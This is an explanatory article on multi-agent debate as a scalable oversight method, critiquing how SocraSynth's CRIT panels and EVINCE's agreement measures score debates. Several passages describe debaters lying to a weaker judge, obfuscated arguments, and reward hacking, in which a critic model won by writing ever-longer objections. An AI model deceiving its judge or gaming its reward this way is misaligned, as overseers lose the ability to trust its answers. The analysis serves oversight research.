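# Multi-agent debate as a scalable oversight method: how debate transcripts are scored and where holistic scoring falls short

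## How a debate between AI systems is meant to help a weaker judge

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a claim in front of a judge. The judge may be a person or a model, and usually knows less or reasons less well than the debaters. After reading the transcript, the full text of the exchange, the judge decides which side was right. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which aims to keep supervision accurate as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) made the original proposal at OpenAI. According to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, language models were then too weak to test the idea, so the three researchers worked mostly on concepts and a toy experiment.

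*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with a coding model that submits a large, complicated change to a company's software. Checking all of it would take an expert a long time, so a second model is rewarded for finding a fault. It claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coding model traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right. The second model disputes one step, a call to a software library, and claims that the library does not behave that way. The coding model cites the library's documentation, and the second model replies that the production system runs a different version. The supervisor can then settle the dispute by looking up which version is running, without understanding the whole change.

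### The 2018 game

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each gives an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads everything and names a winner. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each debater tries only to maximize its own chance of winning. The judge follows plain written instructions, such as "pick the debater who made the truest and most useful statement."

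"AI Safety via Debate" motivates debate by considering tasks that simpler kinds of supervision can't handle. People can demonstrate some tasks. They can't demonstrate a backflip for an oddly shaped robot, but they can recognize a good one. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice, and another system could point it out. But the alleged flaw may itself be a mistake, so somebody has to be able to answer the critic, and so on. Letting this series of answers and objections continue leads to debate.

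Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any of these statements could feel sure and be wrong, so the debate should continue until one debater can think of nothing more that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. A debater who switches to Hawaii partway through has conceded. The full reason for the right answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the transcript follows only one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go, where an amateur cannot evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score when two professionals finish a game.

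For one path to stand in for the whole tree, a debater must be able to win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, however many others there were. The 2018 game uses this scoring rule. Human debaters would find it odd, because in competitive debating a side loses credit for leaving an opponent's argument unanswered. "AI safety via debate" predicts that judges will have trouble with the rule. If Bob makes one moving point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, a judge may be tempted to go on believing the moving one. A judge who scores the general impression each side made is in effect no longer applying the rule.

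The rule also needs adjusting for arguments that rely on many pieces of weak evidence, since any single piece is easy to attack. The proposed adjustment is for debaters to state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can win only by showing that the confidence was too high.

In the toy experiment, two debaters saw a whole image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small image classifier that saw only those pixels. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. The demonstration is clean, but it doesn't test fake evidence, since debaters could only choose which real pixels to reveal.

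### Why honesty should win

The whole proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." "AI Safety via Debate" describes this as an empirical matter that could differ from setting to setting. The parts of the claim are easier to assess separately because they fail for different reasons.

If Alice gives reasons for a wrong answer, either one of the reasons is false or the reasons do not support the answer. The same is true of whatever she offers in support of the bad reason, and so on down to a small claim. This is close to a matter of logic when the parts of an argument combine by a fixed rule, such as addition. It is less certain when the conclusion comes from weighing many considerations against each other, and Irving and colleagues said they did not know whether focusing on a single consideration gives the right result in general.

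The opponent also has to be able to find the false part. The proposal relies on Bob being as able as Alice, which holds if both are copies of one model. But equal ability may not be enough, because finding a mistake can be much harder than making one. An argument can also be so long that neither debater can locate the false step, even if both know there is one. This is called an obfuscated argument.

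The judge then has to recognise the false part once it stands alone. The paper describes a hypothetical proof, thousands of pages long and in a field the judge has never studied, where the dispute narrows to a single inference about "left adjoints" and "forgetful functors". A judge with basic mathematics could check the form of that inference without knowing what the words mean. The paper predicts that readers will find this unsettling, and questions whether a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical. It also raises concerns about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true.

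If all of this holds, a debater can always answer a lie with a reply that helps the judge see it, and no such reply exists against an honest opponent because there is no lie to reveal. Telling the truth is then the winning strategy when each side makes the best move available. The hope is that both debaters are honest in every Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

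Real training may not get near such a state. The 2018 paper describes one bad outcome, a cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to catch lies for lack of practice, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda also from 2018, questions whether the central assumption holds outside statements that are easy to fact-check.

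### A false sum

Suppose the question is what eight invoices add up to. The amounts are 14, 9, 23, 5, 17, 8, 12 and 6, and the true total is 94. Alice says 104. The judge has time for a few small additions and can open one invoice.

The rules require Alice to give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to her total. The true subtotals are 51 and 43, which make 94, so Alice must lie about at least one of them. She says 51 and 53. Bob, who has added up the invoices himself, points to the 53. Alice splits it into 25 for the fifth and sixth invoices and 28 for the last two. Bob points to the 28. Alice says that the last two invoices are for 12 and 16, and Bob points to the 16. The judge opens the last invoice and sees that it is for 6, so Alice loses.

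The judge did three additions and looked at one invoice out of eight. Because every round halves the list, a million invoices would take only about twenty rounds. If Alice had given the correct total, 94, she could have given true subtotals in every round, and Bob would have had no error to point out.

Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the prime numbers below a very large limit, and the judge tests a single number for primality at the end. Bob's job is much harder in this version because he has to know the right count for every range Alice mentions, which may mean going through exponentially many numbers.

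### The complexity result

The 2018 paper also contains a theorem about how far this can go in principle. The theorem uses two ideas from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory it takes to solve a problem. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, and such algorithms are usually treated as feasible. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes perfect play in a version of Go with a turn limit, and predicting a deterministic physical process over exponentially many steps, provided that a description of its state stays small.

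The formal model of debate replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads the question q and the debaters' statements and outputs yes or no. On its own, H can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If a single AI system may supply a piece of evidence x, the answer is yes when some x passes H's check, written ∃x H(q, x). This is the class NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. If Bob may then reply with some y, Alice wins when she has a statement x for which H outputs yes whatever Bob replies, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each additional exchange adds another ∃ ("there is a statement such that") and ∀ ("for every reply"). Theorists already knew that any problem in PSPACE takes this form if the number of statements may grow polynomially with the question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying idea to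 1981 work on alternating Turing machines. So for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer.

A judge with time only for short checks can reach the right verdict on problems it might need exponentially long to solve alone, if two perfect debaters argue over them. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other names a single step as wrong. The judge then reads only that step's location, result and two inputs. For a computation made of m elementary logic operations, this is at most log₂ m + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations.

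None of this carries over directly to debates between language models, and Irving and colleagues themselves described the complexity arguments as "analogies only". The most serious gap is that the debaters in the theorem have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the honest side may need exponentially many steps to win, so an honest model with ordinary computing power could be right and still lose. In the paper's protocols, a polynomial amount of work is always enough for the honest side, but that side must be able to write out a complete argument that people could, with enough time, check in full. Li and colleagues restore the ability to narrow the debate to sub-claims, but only for claims where a few small errors among the sub-claims would not overturn the conclusion. For those claims, they prove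 that honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does.

The theorem also assumes a judge, H, chosen to suit the problem, that applies its check without error. A person reading an argument has no such procedure, and their verdicts depend on mood, patience and prior belief.

Free text also lacks the rules that led to a checkable fact in the invoice example, where Alice had to split her claim into parts that added up and Bob had to choose one of them. In the experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), each debater writes up to 150 words in each of three rounds, and the judge then picks an answer. Nothing in this format forces the debate to end at a checkable fact. It may do so when the debaters are good, but the PSPACE theorem doesn't guarantee it.

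### Formats and baselines

Experimenters have tried several arrangements, and results from one often do not transfer to another. The table gives the ones that matter later on.

| Format | Who addresses the judge | Where the positions come from |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with assigned sides | Two debaters, for opposing answers | The experimenter gives each debater an answer to defend |
| Open debate | Two debaters, for opposing answers | One debater chooses its answer and the other must oppose it |
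| Proposer and critic | A proposer and a critic | The proposer writes its own answer; the critic attacks it or, in some versions, may agree |
| Consultancy | One consultant | The experimenter gives the consultant an answer, which is wrong half of the time |
| Open consultancy | One consultant | The consultant chooses its answer |
| Direct question answering | Nobody | The judge answers alone |

Assigning the debaters sides is a change from the 2018 game, in which nobody had to defend a falsehood. It appeals to experimenters because exactly one debater is wrong in every debate, so they can count how often the correct one wins. If an honest debater beats any liar, a debater trained to win should end up honest. Khan and colleagues have both debaters write at the same time in each round, when they can see only the earlier rounds. They also show each debate to model judges twice, swapping the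 debaters' order the second time, because such judges tend to favour a debater for its place in the order. In a variant called interactive debate, the judge may comment or ask questions between rounds.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a proposer-critic format in which the critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win or lose. The critic acts more like a checker than an advocate assigned a side.

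Consultancy stands in for ordinary training from human feedback, where a model is trained to win an evaluator's approval and no opponent argues against it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes consultancy as a worst-case version of that training, and concedes that it is probably a weak baseline because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time. Open consultancy is a fairer baseline, and it also shows whether a judge will accept whichever answer the stronger model already favors.

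Direct question answering, where the judge answers alone, is a harder test for debate than consultancy. If debate beats consultancy but does no better than the judge alone, the opponent has undone the damage that a persuasive consultant causes, but the judge has gained nothing from listening to the debaters. Kenton and colleagues found roughly this in their 2024 experiments on tasks where the judge saw everything that the debaters saw. When the debaters have a text that the judge cannot see, researchers often also test the judge with access to the text, as a rough upper bound on the judge's accuracy.

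Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use a different baseline. They ask each judge for an answer before and after the debate, and compare the second answer with the first.

### Debates that end in agreement or a vote

Much of the literature on "multi-agent debate" studies a different method, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own over a few rounds and then settle on a result. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) surveyed 141 studies and found no accepted definition of the term. One early paper has the models work towards a common final answer, another does not require them to agree, and a third puts a judge in charge. The debates usually end with a vote.

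Participants in these discussions share the goal of improving the group's answer. None of them gains from another's mistake, and there is often no weaker party whose judgment needs protecting. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether a supervisor could have caught a capable model in an error. It is also no evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because no participant was rewarded for doing either.

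*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a hybrid in which models work through their disagreement cooperatively before a judge decides. This helped the weakest judges most, while stronger judges did better with adversarial debate. From here on, "debate" means the judged kind unless otherwise noted.

### What the verdict is for

A verdict can inform a person who has to decide something now, in which case a wrong verdict misleads one reader about one question. The experiments of Carro and colleagues fit this use. People read a debate about a scientific or technological development that few of them know well, and the debate succeeds if they hold the right belief more often after reading it than before.

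The 2018 proposal was meant for training, where the judge's verdict becomes a reward and an algorithm adjusts the debaters over many debates to earn more of it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) apply this to mathematics problems. One model writes a solution, a critic from the same model attacks it, and a weaker judge model votes eight times on whether the solution is right. If six of the eight votes go to the solution, its author receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

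After training, the debate is optional. Irving and colleagues would use the trained model's answer directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) would keep the second model running, without a human judge, and trust an answer as long as that model raises no objection.

Errors by the judge do far more harm in training, because the models learn from them. If the judge regularly accepts a certain kind of bad argument, training produces more arguments of that kind, which researchers call reward hacking. Elasky and colleagues add that accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, whereas a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward. When there is a critic, though, a wrongful rejection also does harm, since it rewards the critic for a bad objection. In the 2026 training runs of Kenton and colleagues, debate reduced reward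 hacking compared with training against the same judge without a critic. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it was winning on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe whichever side wrote more.

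## SocraSynth: a debate scored by a panel of models

SocraSynth uses debate to inform a person and does not train a model on the verdicts. Edward Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford, presented the system in *SocraSynth* (2024). Chang compares a person questioning a language model to a ten-year-old who joins a discussion among Nobel laureates. The child can't think of the questions that would draw out the best answers, so SocraSynth has language models question each other while the person moderates.

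The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003, and Google's Bard. These models date from 2022 and 2023 and are several generations behind those of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about what current debaters or judges can do. But the scoring method does not depend on the model generation, and most of its problems are visible in the marks that Chang published.

### From the subject to the closing remarks

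A human moderator sets the subject and runs the debate without contributing arguments. Two models, one defending the proposition and the other opposing it, each suggest topics within the subject and then agree on a list that gives both sides something to argue. A separate panel of models judges the debate, and a person makes any decision the debate was about.

In the central technique, which Chang calls "conditional statistics", every prompt to a debater contains its side, the opponent's arguments so far and a number called contentiousness, which sets how hard the debater should oppose. The moderator explains in the first prompt that 0 means complete agreement and 1 means playing devil's advocate. In the published pseudo-code, the proponent writes first in each round, and the opponent reads the new text before replying. The opponent therefore has the last word in every round and in the closing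 remarks, an advantage that Khan and colleagues avoided by having both debaters write at the same time.

Contentiousness starts at 0.9 for the opening arguments. Before each round of rebuttals, the program divides it by 1.2, so in round n it is 0.9 / 1.2ⁿ. The rebuttals continue as long as the result is above 0.1:

| Rebuttal round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
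| Contentiousness | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The twelfth value is 0.101, just above the limit. The thirteenth division gives 0.084, which ends the loop, and the debaters write their closing remarks at that level. The divisor is adjustable. A divisor of 1.5 would allow only five rounds of rebuttals. The pseudo-code also permits a divisor of 1, which would leave the value unchanged, so the loop would never end.

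The loop also ends early if the debate's score falls from one round to the next. A procedure called CRIT assigns this score after each round. Chang describes the rule as stopping when the quality of argument reaches a plateau, but the code continues when two consecutive scores are equal. The score covers both sides' arguments together, so a drop does not show which debater got worse. The debate could also end because the model scored a round slightly more harshly, even if the arguments were no worse.

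In the experiments, Chang seems to have set contentiousness by hand. In the second round of the main debate, one agent introduced itself as having "a disagreement strength of 0.9", although the schedule would have given 0.75. The moderator later lowered the setting to 0.3 in a single step and asked both agents for a joint proposal. These debates therefore did not test the gradual schedule.

### What contentiousness changes

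Chang tested GPT-4 at five contentiousness settings on gene editing for health, and the setting changed the model's position as well as its tone. At 0.9 the model argued that gene editing "should NOT be allowed". At 0.5 it gave equal weight to benefits and risks, and at 0 it called gene editing a "groundbreaking advance" and supported it completely.

A concession in SocraSynth may not mean that the other side argued better, because both debaters soften when someone lowers their contentiousness setting. In the 2018 game of Irving and colleagues, by contrast, a debater gives up an answer only by losing. When the SocraSynth setting was 0.3, the agent that had argued for regulation began to recommend self-regulation and industry-led certification, which its opponent had proposed. The opponent's arguments may have persuaded it, but the lower setting would explain the change equally well.

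Chang values a high setting mainly because it pushes a model away from its default opinion, much as a vegetarian with no other food might eat meat. The model then produces arguments it would not have offered in response to a simple question, which helps a reader who wants to hear the whole range of views. Chang also expects debate to remove false claims, assuming that two agents will very rarely share a false premise.

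A number such as 0.7 leaves moderate disagreement open to the model's interpretation. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) replaces the number with written instructions. Its cooperative prompt tells debaters to "concede points readily when the other side has merit", while its adversarial prompt allows agreement only after a debater has tried hard to refute the other view. The paper also includes neutral turns with no instruction about tone, so the effect of tone can be separated from the effect of debate itself. SocraSynth has no such comparison. Chang's next system, *EVINCE* (2024), uses measures of the debaters' agreement to steer the debate.

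### How CRIT scores an argument

Chang introduced CRIT a year before SocraSynth, in *Prompting Large Language Models With the Socratic Method* (2023), which turns methods of Socratic questioning into prompts for models such as GPT-3. These methods include elenchus, or cross-examination, which tests whether a reason supports a conclusion, and dialectic, which looks for opposing reasons.

CRIT takes a document and first finds its main claim, written Ω. It then lists the reasons that the document gives for the claim. Each reason r receives two marks: γ for validity, meaning how well the reason supports the claim if one accepts it, and θ for the credibility of its source. If a reason is itself a claim taken from another document, CRIT looks for that document and applies the whole procedure to it. Next, it finds rival reasons, which count against the claim, and marks those as well. The final score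 Γ is a weighted sum of the products:

Γ = Σ w · γ · θ, taken over the reasons and the rival reasons.

The model then explains the score and considers whether the argument would hold in other contexts.

Suppose a report gives two reasons for widening a road. The first is a forecast by the construction company that wants the contract. It would strongly support the recommendation if true, so it gets 9 out of 10 for validity, but it gets only 3 for credibility, and the product is 27 out of a possible 100. The second is the city's own traffic counts, which support the recommendation less directly. They get 6 for validity and 8 for credibility, and the product is 48. Multiplying by credibility therefore ranks the traffic counts above the forecast, even though the forecast scores higher on validity.

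Chang's pseudo-code omits the weights, so it is unclear how rival reasons affect a claim's score. A strong reason against a claim should lower the claim's score, but it raises the score if its product enters the sum with a positive weight. Chang could fix this by using a negative weight or by giving rival reasons higher marks the less they damage the claim, but the pseudo-code specifies neither. The judges in the policy debate avoided the problem by adding up each side's marks separately.

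### Reasonableness instead of truth

Chang asks the judges to assess whether arguments are reasonable rather than whether they are true. Chang's example is the question "Should Musk have bought Twitter?", which a judge could not answer by looking it up. People who agree on all the facts of the purchase may still answer differently because they care about different consequences.

The choice has clear advantages for such questions. A judge told to find the truth would have to rely on its own opinion of the purchase, so the debate would measure little except that opinion. Whether a reason supports a conclusion is a narrower question, which a judge can assess without taking a side. Both sides may have a reasonable case, which is useful to know before deciding. Chang adds that using several judges with different training should make the scores more uniform, since no single judge is free of bias.

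The choice works much less well when a question does have an answer. In the invoice example, Alice's subtotals added up to her false total, so a judge who considered only how well her reasons supported her claim would give her full marks. The judge can find the error only by tracing the false subtotal to an invoice. In CRIT, the credibility mark and the search for source documents are meant to catch such errors. Without them, the score measures only how coherent an argument is.

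Not scoring for truth also makes the judges hard to test. If a question has a correct answer, researchers can count how often a judge finds it. Otherwise, they can only check whether judges agree with each other, or whether a judge gives the same verdict after an irrelevant change. Chang did both in the policy debate.

### The policy debate

Two GPT-4 agents debated whether to regulate the use of large language models in academic research, with Agent A for regulation and Agent B against. Each proposed five topics, and they reduced the ten to five: ethical standards and innovation, data privacy and barriers to entry, academic self-governance and outside oversight, fair access to resources and partnerships with industry, and global and national interests.

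The exchange on data privacy is typical. Agent A admitted that compliance costs money and suggested grants for smaller institutions. Agent B replied that grants tend to go to groups that are already well funded. Agent A then proposed fees scaled to an institution's size, and Agent B answered that these would create bureaucratic problems. Neither agent cited a law, a study or an institution, so a judge had nothing to look up. After four rounds, both agents wrote closing remarks on all five topics.

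Three models judged the debate: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each identified the arguments, scored both sides out of ten on every topic and named a winner. In the first run, Agent A's points were treated as the arguments and Agent B's as the counterarguments. Chang then repeated the scoring with these roles swapped, to see whether the side treated as the arguer had an advantage. Each cell in the table gives Agent A's score first.

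| Topic | davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | davinci-003, swapped | GPT-3.5, swapped | GPT-4, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and innovation | 8–6 | 8–7 | 8–7 | 7–8 | 7–8 | 8–7 |
| Privacy and entry | 7–5 | 7–6 | 9–6 | 8–9 | 8–7 | 8–6 |
| Oversight | 9–5 | 6–7 | 7–6 | 8–6 | 8–7 | 7–6 |
| Resources and partnerships | 6–8 | 8–6 | 8–7 | 8–7 | 8–7 | 7–7 |
| Global and national | 7–8 | 7–7 | 7–6 | 7–8 | 8–7 | 8–7 |
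| **Total** | **37–32** | **36–33** | **39–32** | **38–38** | **39–36** | **38–33** |

Agent A won five of the six evaluations and tied the other, in which text-davinci-003 gave each side 38 in the swapped run. Chang instead writes that Agent A won under all three judges in both runs, and that this "bolsters confidence in the CRIT evaluation".

The totals also hide a good deal of disagreement. In the first run, text-davinci-003 scored Agent B higher on resources and on global interests. Agent A led by five points overall, but four of those came from oversight, and without that topic the score would have been 28–27. In the swapped run, the same judge scored Agent B one point higher on three of the five topics, but the totals were tied because Agent A led by two points on oversight and one on resources. GPT-3.5 also scored Agent B higher on one topic in each run. Across all thirty comparisons,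 Agent A was ahead in 21, Agent B in seven, and two were level.

The total score weights every topic equally, though nobody in the experiment decided that the topics matter equally for policy. A university that cared mostly about industry partnerships might take text-davinci-003's first verdict as a reason to oppose regulation, even though Agent A wins on total score.

Swapping the roles was a sensible test, but the results are less reassuring than the list of winners suggests. text-davinci-003's verdict reversed on three of the five topics. Its mark for Agent B on privacy and entry rose from 5 to 9, a change nearly as large as the total margin in its first run. GPT-4 was steadier, and its verdict changed only on resources, from a narrow win for Agent A to a tie. Since the swap should not affect how good an argument is, changes this large suggest that small differences in the totals mean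 very little.

### Who the judges were and what they marked

In this experiment GPT-4 played both debaters and was also one of the three judges, although Chang says the judging models are different from the debating models, which should make the evaluation more objective. The other two judges also came from OpenAI, and Chang describes the panel's knowledge and biases as only "subtly different". Agreement among these judges is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges would be.

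GPT-4 gave Agent A the largest margin of any judge in both runs, and it may have favored regulation before reading the debate. A preference for its own writing would not by itself favor Agent A, because GPT-4 wrote both sides. With a single transcript, we can't tell whether a prior leaning or better arguments by Agent A produced the margin. Asking each judge for its view before the debate, as Carro and colleagues did, would have helped. The later system in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) at least takes its CRIT judge from a different model family than the debaters, to reduce the preference for a model's own style.

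In the published judgments, the judges also scored only validity (γ), not the credibility of sources (θ). The agents had cited almost nothing, so there were few sources to assess. The totals in the table are therefore sums of γ, without the multiplication by θ that CRIT prescribes.

The judges' written reasons show how a debater can get credit for an argument without answering the objection to it. In the fourth round, Agent A proposed "agile regulation", with rules that change as technology does. Agent B objected that regulators are too slow and bureaucratic to work this way. Agent A's closing remarks praised the idea again without answering the objection. GPT-4, as judge, still counted the proposal in Agent A's favor because it showed that Agent A appreciated Agent B's concerns about innovation and practicality. Under the scoring rule in "AI safety via debate", the judge would have had to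 decide whether the objection was correct.

An explanation can also misdescribe the scores it is meant to justify. Text-davinci-003 listed global and national interests among Agent A's strengths, with a score of 7 out of 10, although it had just given Agent B an 8 on that topic. It named resources, where Agent B also scored 8, as Agent B's main strength and did not mention Agent B's 8 on global and national interests.

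Chang also had the judges compare the debate with an ordinary question-and-answer session on the same subject. They rated the debate better in depth and quality, often citing the solutions it offered, such as agile regulation or lighter rules for small institutions. Chang gives no scores for this comparison. Several rounds of objections plausibly produce more detailed proposals than one answer does, but the judges could not determine whether the proposals would work.

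Chang has since moved away from this kind of scoring. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) uses it as a baseline for testing the method that replaces it.

### The hepatitis case

The other main experiment used a question with a known answer. Chang took a case from a public collection of 4,921 records on the data-sharing site Kaggle, each listing symptoms and a diagnosis. The patient's symptoms included yellowish skin and eyes, dark urine, itching, fatigue and abdominal pain, and the patient had received a blood transfusion and unsterile injections. The recorded diagnosis was hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver.

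Given the same symptoms, with contentiousness set to 0.9, Bard diagnosed jaundice and GPT-4 diagnosed hepatitis. Asked to defend its answer, Bard argued that jaundice was the more specific diagnosis, and that transfusions and unsterile injections raise the risk of jaundice "but not hepatitis". GPT-4 replied that jaundice is a symptom, so a doctor still has to find its cause, and that contaminated needles and blood can transmit hepatitis B and C. Bard then accepted the hepatitis diagnosis.

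This is a small example of how debate can expose an error. Bard made a false medical claim, and GPT-4 refuted it with a specific fact that a reader could check in a textbook. Bard's claim also fits badly with its own opening answer, where it said that transfusions and injections can transmit infections that damage the liver.

Chang concludes that the case shows the limits of relying on one model's answer. But GPT-4 was right from the start, so the debate corrected Bard without improving on GPT-4 alone. A single case also can't show whether such debates move towards the truth or towards whichever model argues more forcefully, because here the more forceful model was also right. Testing this would require cases where the better arguer starts with the wrong diagnosis. The panel of judges and CRIT played no part in the result, which came from one debater's concession and a comparison with the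 record.

With contentiousness lowered to 0.3, the two models jointly recommended questions for a doctor to ask and tests to order. Chang presents these recommendations as a benefit of the debate and says the questions go beyond what most general practitioners ask, but the experiment included no practitioners for comparison. GPT-4's opening answer already contained all four recommended kinds of test (liver function tests, a hepatitis panel, serology and imaging). It also suggested asking about nausea, vomiting, fever and joint pain. The main additions after the debate were questions about when the symptoms began and whether they were getting worse.

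The experiment was meant to show that SocraSynth can find mistaken diagnoses. Chang assumed that about 5% of the recorded diagnoses were wrong, based on research into diagnostic errors in the United States. But in this case the models eventually agreed with the record, so there was no mistake to find. If they had disagreed with it, someone would still have had to run the tests to learn who was right.

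Duplicates also make the collection look larger than it is. *EVINCE* uses the same data, and removing duplicates leaves 304 distinct cases across 40 diseases. The collection treats hepatitis A, B, C, D and E as separate diagnoses, a distinction that the debate between Bard and GPT-4 left to laboratory tests.

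## EVINCE: steering a debate by measures of agreement

In SocraSynth, a moderator or a fixed schedule lowered contentiousness regardless of what the debaters had said. Chang's next system, EVINCE, tries to adjust it based on the state of the debate. Each model lists its most likely answers, gives each one a probability and argues for the list. After every round, the program compares the two lists to determine whether the models should keep opposing each other, become more conciliatory or stop.

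An earlier version of the system, described in *Ensuring Diagnosis Accuracy in Healthcare AI with the EVINCE framework* (Chang, 2024), already had models exchange probabilities. But the program still halved contentiousness each round, from 0.9 down to the last value above 0.1, so every debate ran for three rounds regardless of what happened in them. The January 2025 version of *EVINCE* replaces this schedule with measures from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication.

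### Measuring how far apart two models are

A debate from the 2024 paper shows how the measures work. The patient had a high fever, a rash, joint pain and pain behind the eyes, and the confirmed diagnosis was dengue fever. GPT-4 opened with dengue at 60%, chikungunya at 25% and Zika at 15%. Google's Gemini opened with "viral infection" at 60%, autoimmune disease at 20% and bacterial infection at 15%. In the second round, GPT-4 kept its list, while Gemini switched to dengue at 50%, chikungunya at 30% and viral infection at 20%. In the third round, both gave dengue 60%, chikungunya 35% and Zika 5%.

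**Entropy** measures how uncertain one model is. For probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A model that is sure of one answer has an entropy of 0, and an even split between two answers gives 1 bit. The entropy of GPT-4's opening list is 0.44 + 0.50 + 0.41, or about 1.35 bits.

**Wasserstein distance** measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one list into the other. Computing it requires a distance between answers, and the simplest choice is to put any two different diagnoses one unit apart. In the second round GPT-4 had 10 points more than Gemini on dengue and 15 more on Zika, so 25 points have to move and the distance is 0.25.

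**Jensen-Shannon divergence** compares both lists with their average. It is the entropy of the average list minus the average of the two lists' entropies. It ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 bit for lists with nothing in common. For the second round, it is 1.60 − 1.42, or 0.18 bits.

The published probabilities give these values for the whole debate, with Gemini's opening list scaled up to 100%:

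| | Opening | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of GPT-4's list (bits) | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Entropy of Gemini's list (bits) | 1.31 | 1.49 | 1.19 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0 |

The opening values exaggerate the disagreement. Dengue is a viral infection, so Gemini's first answer was vague but compatible with dengue, yet a comparison of labels treats the two answers as unrelated. A finer scale could place them close together, but someone would have to create that scale for every subject.

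EVINCE also uses cross entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measure how badly one list would predict draws from the other. Both become infinite when one model gives positive probability to an answer that the other leaves out, as GPT-4 did with Zika in the second round. This will often happen with short lists of top answers unless the program assigns small probabilities to the missing answers.

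### Mutual information needs more than two lists

The remaining measure, **mutual information**, is the number of bits that one model's answer reveals about the other's:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the joint probability that model A gives answer a and model B gives answer b. Two separate lists do not determine it. Imagine two models that each give flu 50% and dengue 50%. All three rows below fit those lists:

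| How the answers go together | Both flu | Both dengue | One of each | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 bit |
| Unrelated | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Always opposite | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 bit |

The algorithm in *EVINCE* computes mutual information, MI(P_A, P_B), from the two models' current lists, so the result depends on a further rule for pairing the answers into a joint distribution. Running both models on many patients and counting how often each pair of answers occurs would supply a real joint distribution, but it would describe the two models in general, not the current round of one debate.

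The last row of the table shows a separate problem. EVINCE treats mutual information as a sign of agreement, but two models that always contradict each other score as high as two that always agree.

Mutual information also cannot exceed the entropy of either list. If both models move from an even split to 99% for dengue, each list's entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.08, so their mutual information can't exceed 0.08 bits however well they agree. A successful debate can therefore lower the measure. Chang's charts show a normalised version, which can offset this effect, but the loop's specification doesn't include any scaling.

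### The loop

Model A begins with a list of answers and its reasons. Model B sees both before it writes its own list and its refutation, so the two openings are not independent. Contentiousness starts at 0.9. The program records the Wasserstein distance, the mutual information and a CRIT score for the quality of the arguments, then runs another round as long as three conditions hold:

- the distance between the lists has not grown;
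- mutual information has not fallen;
- the quality of the arguments has not fallen.

In each new round, A and B each respond to the other's latest list, and the program updates contentiousness. When a condition fails, the program averages the two current lists and returns the result with the arguments. If the result is still very uncertain, the models identify the missing information, and the system may search for it.

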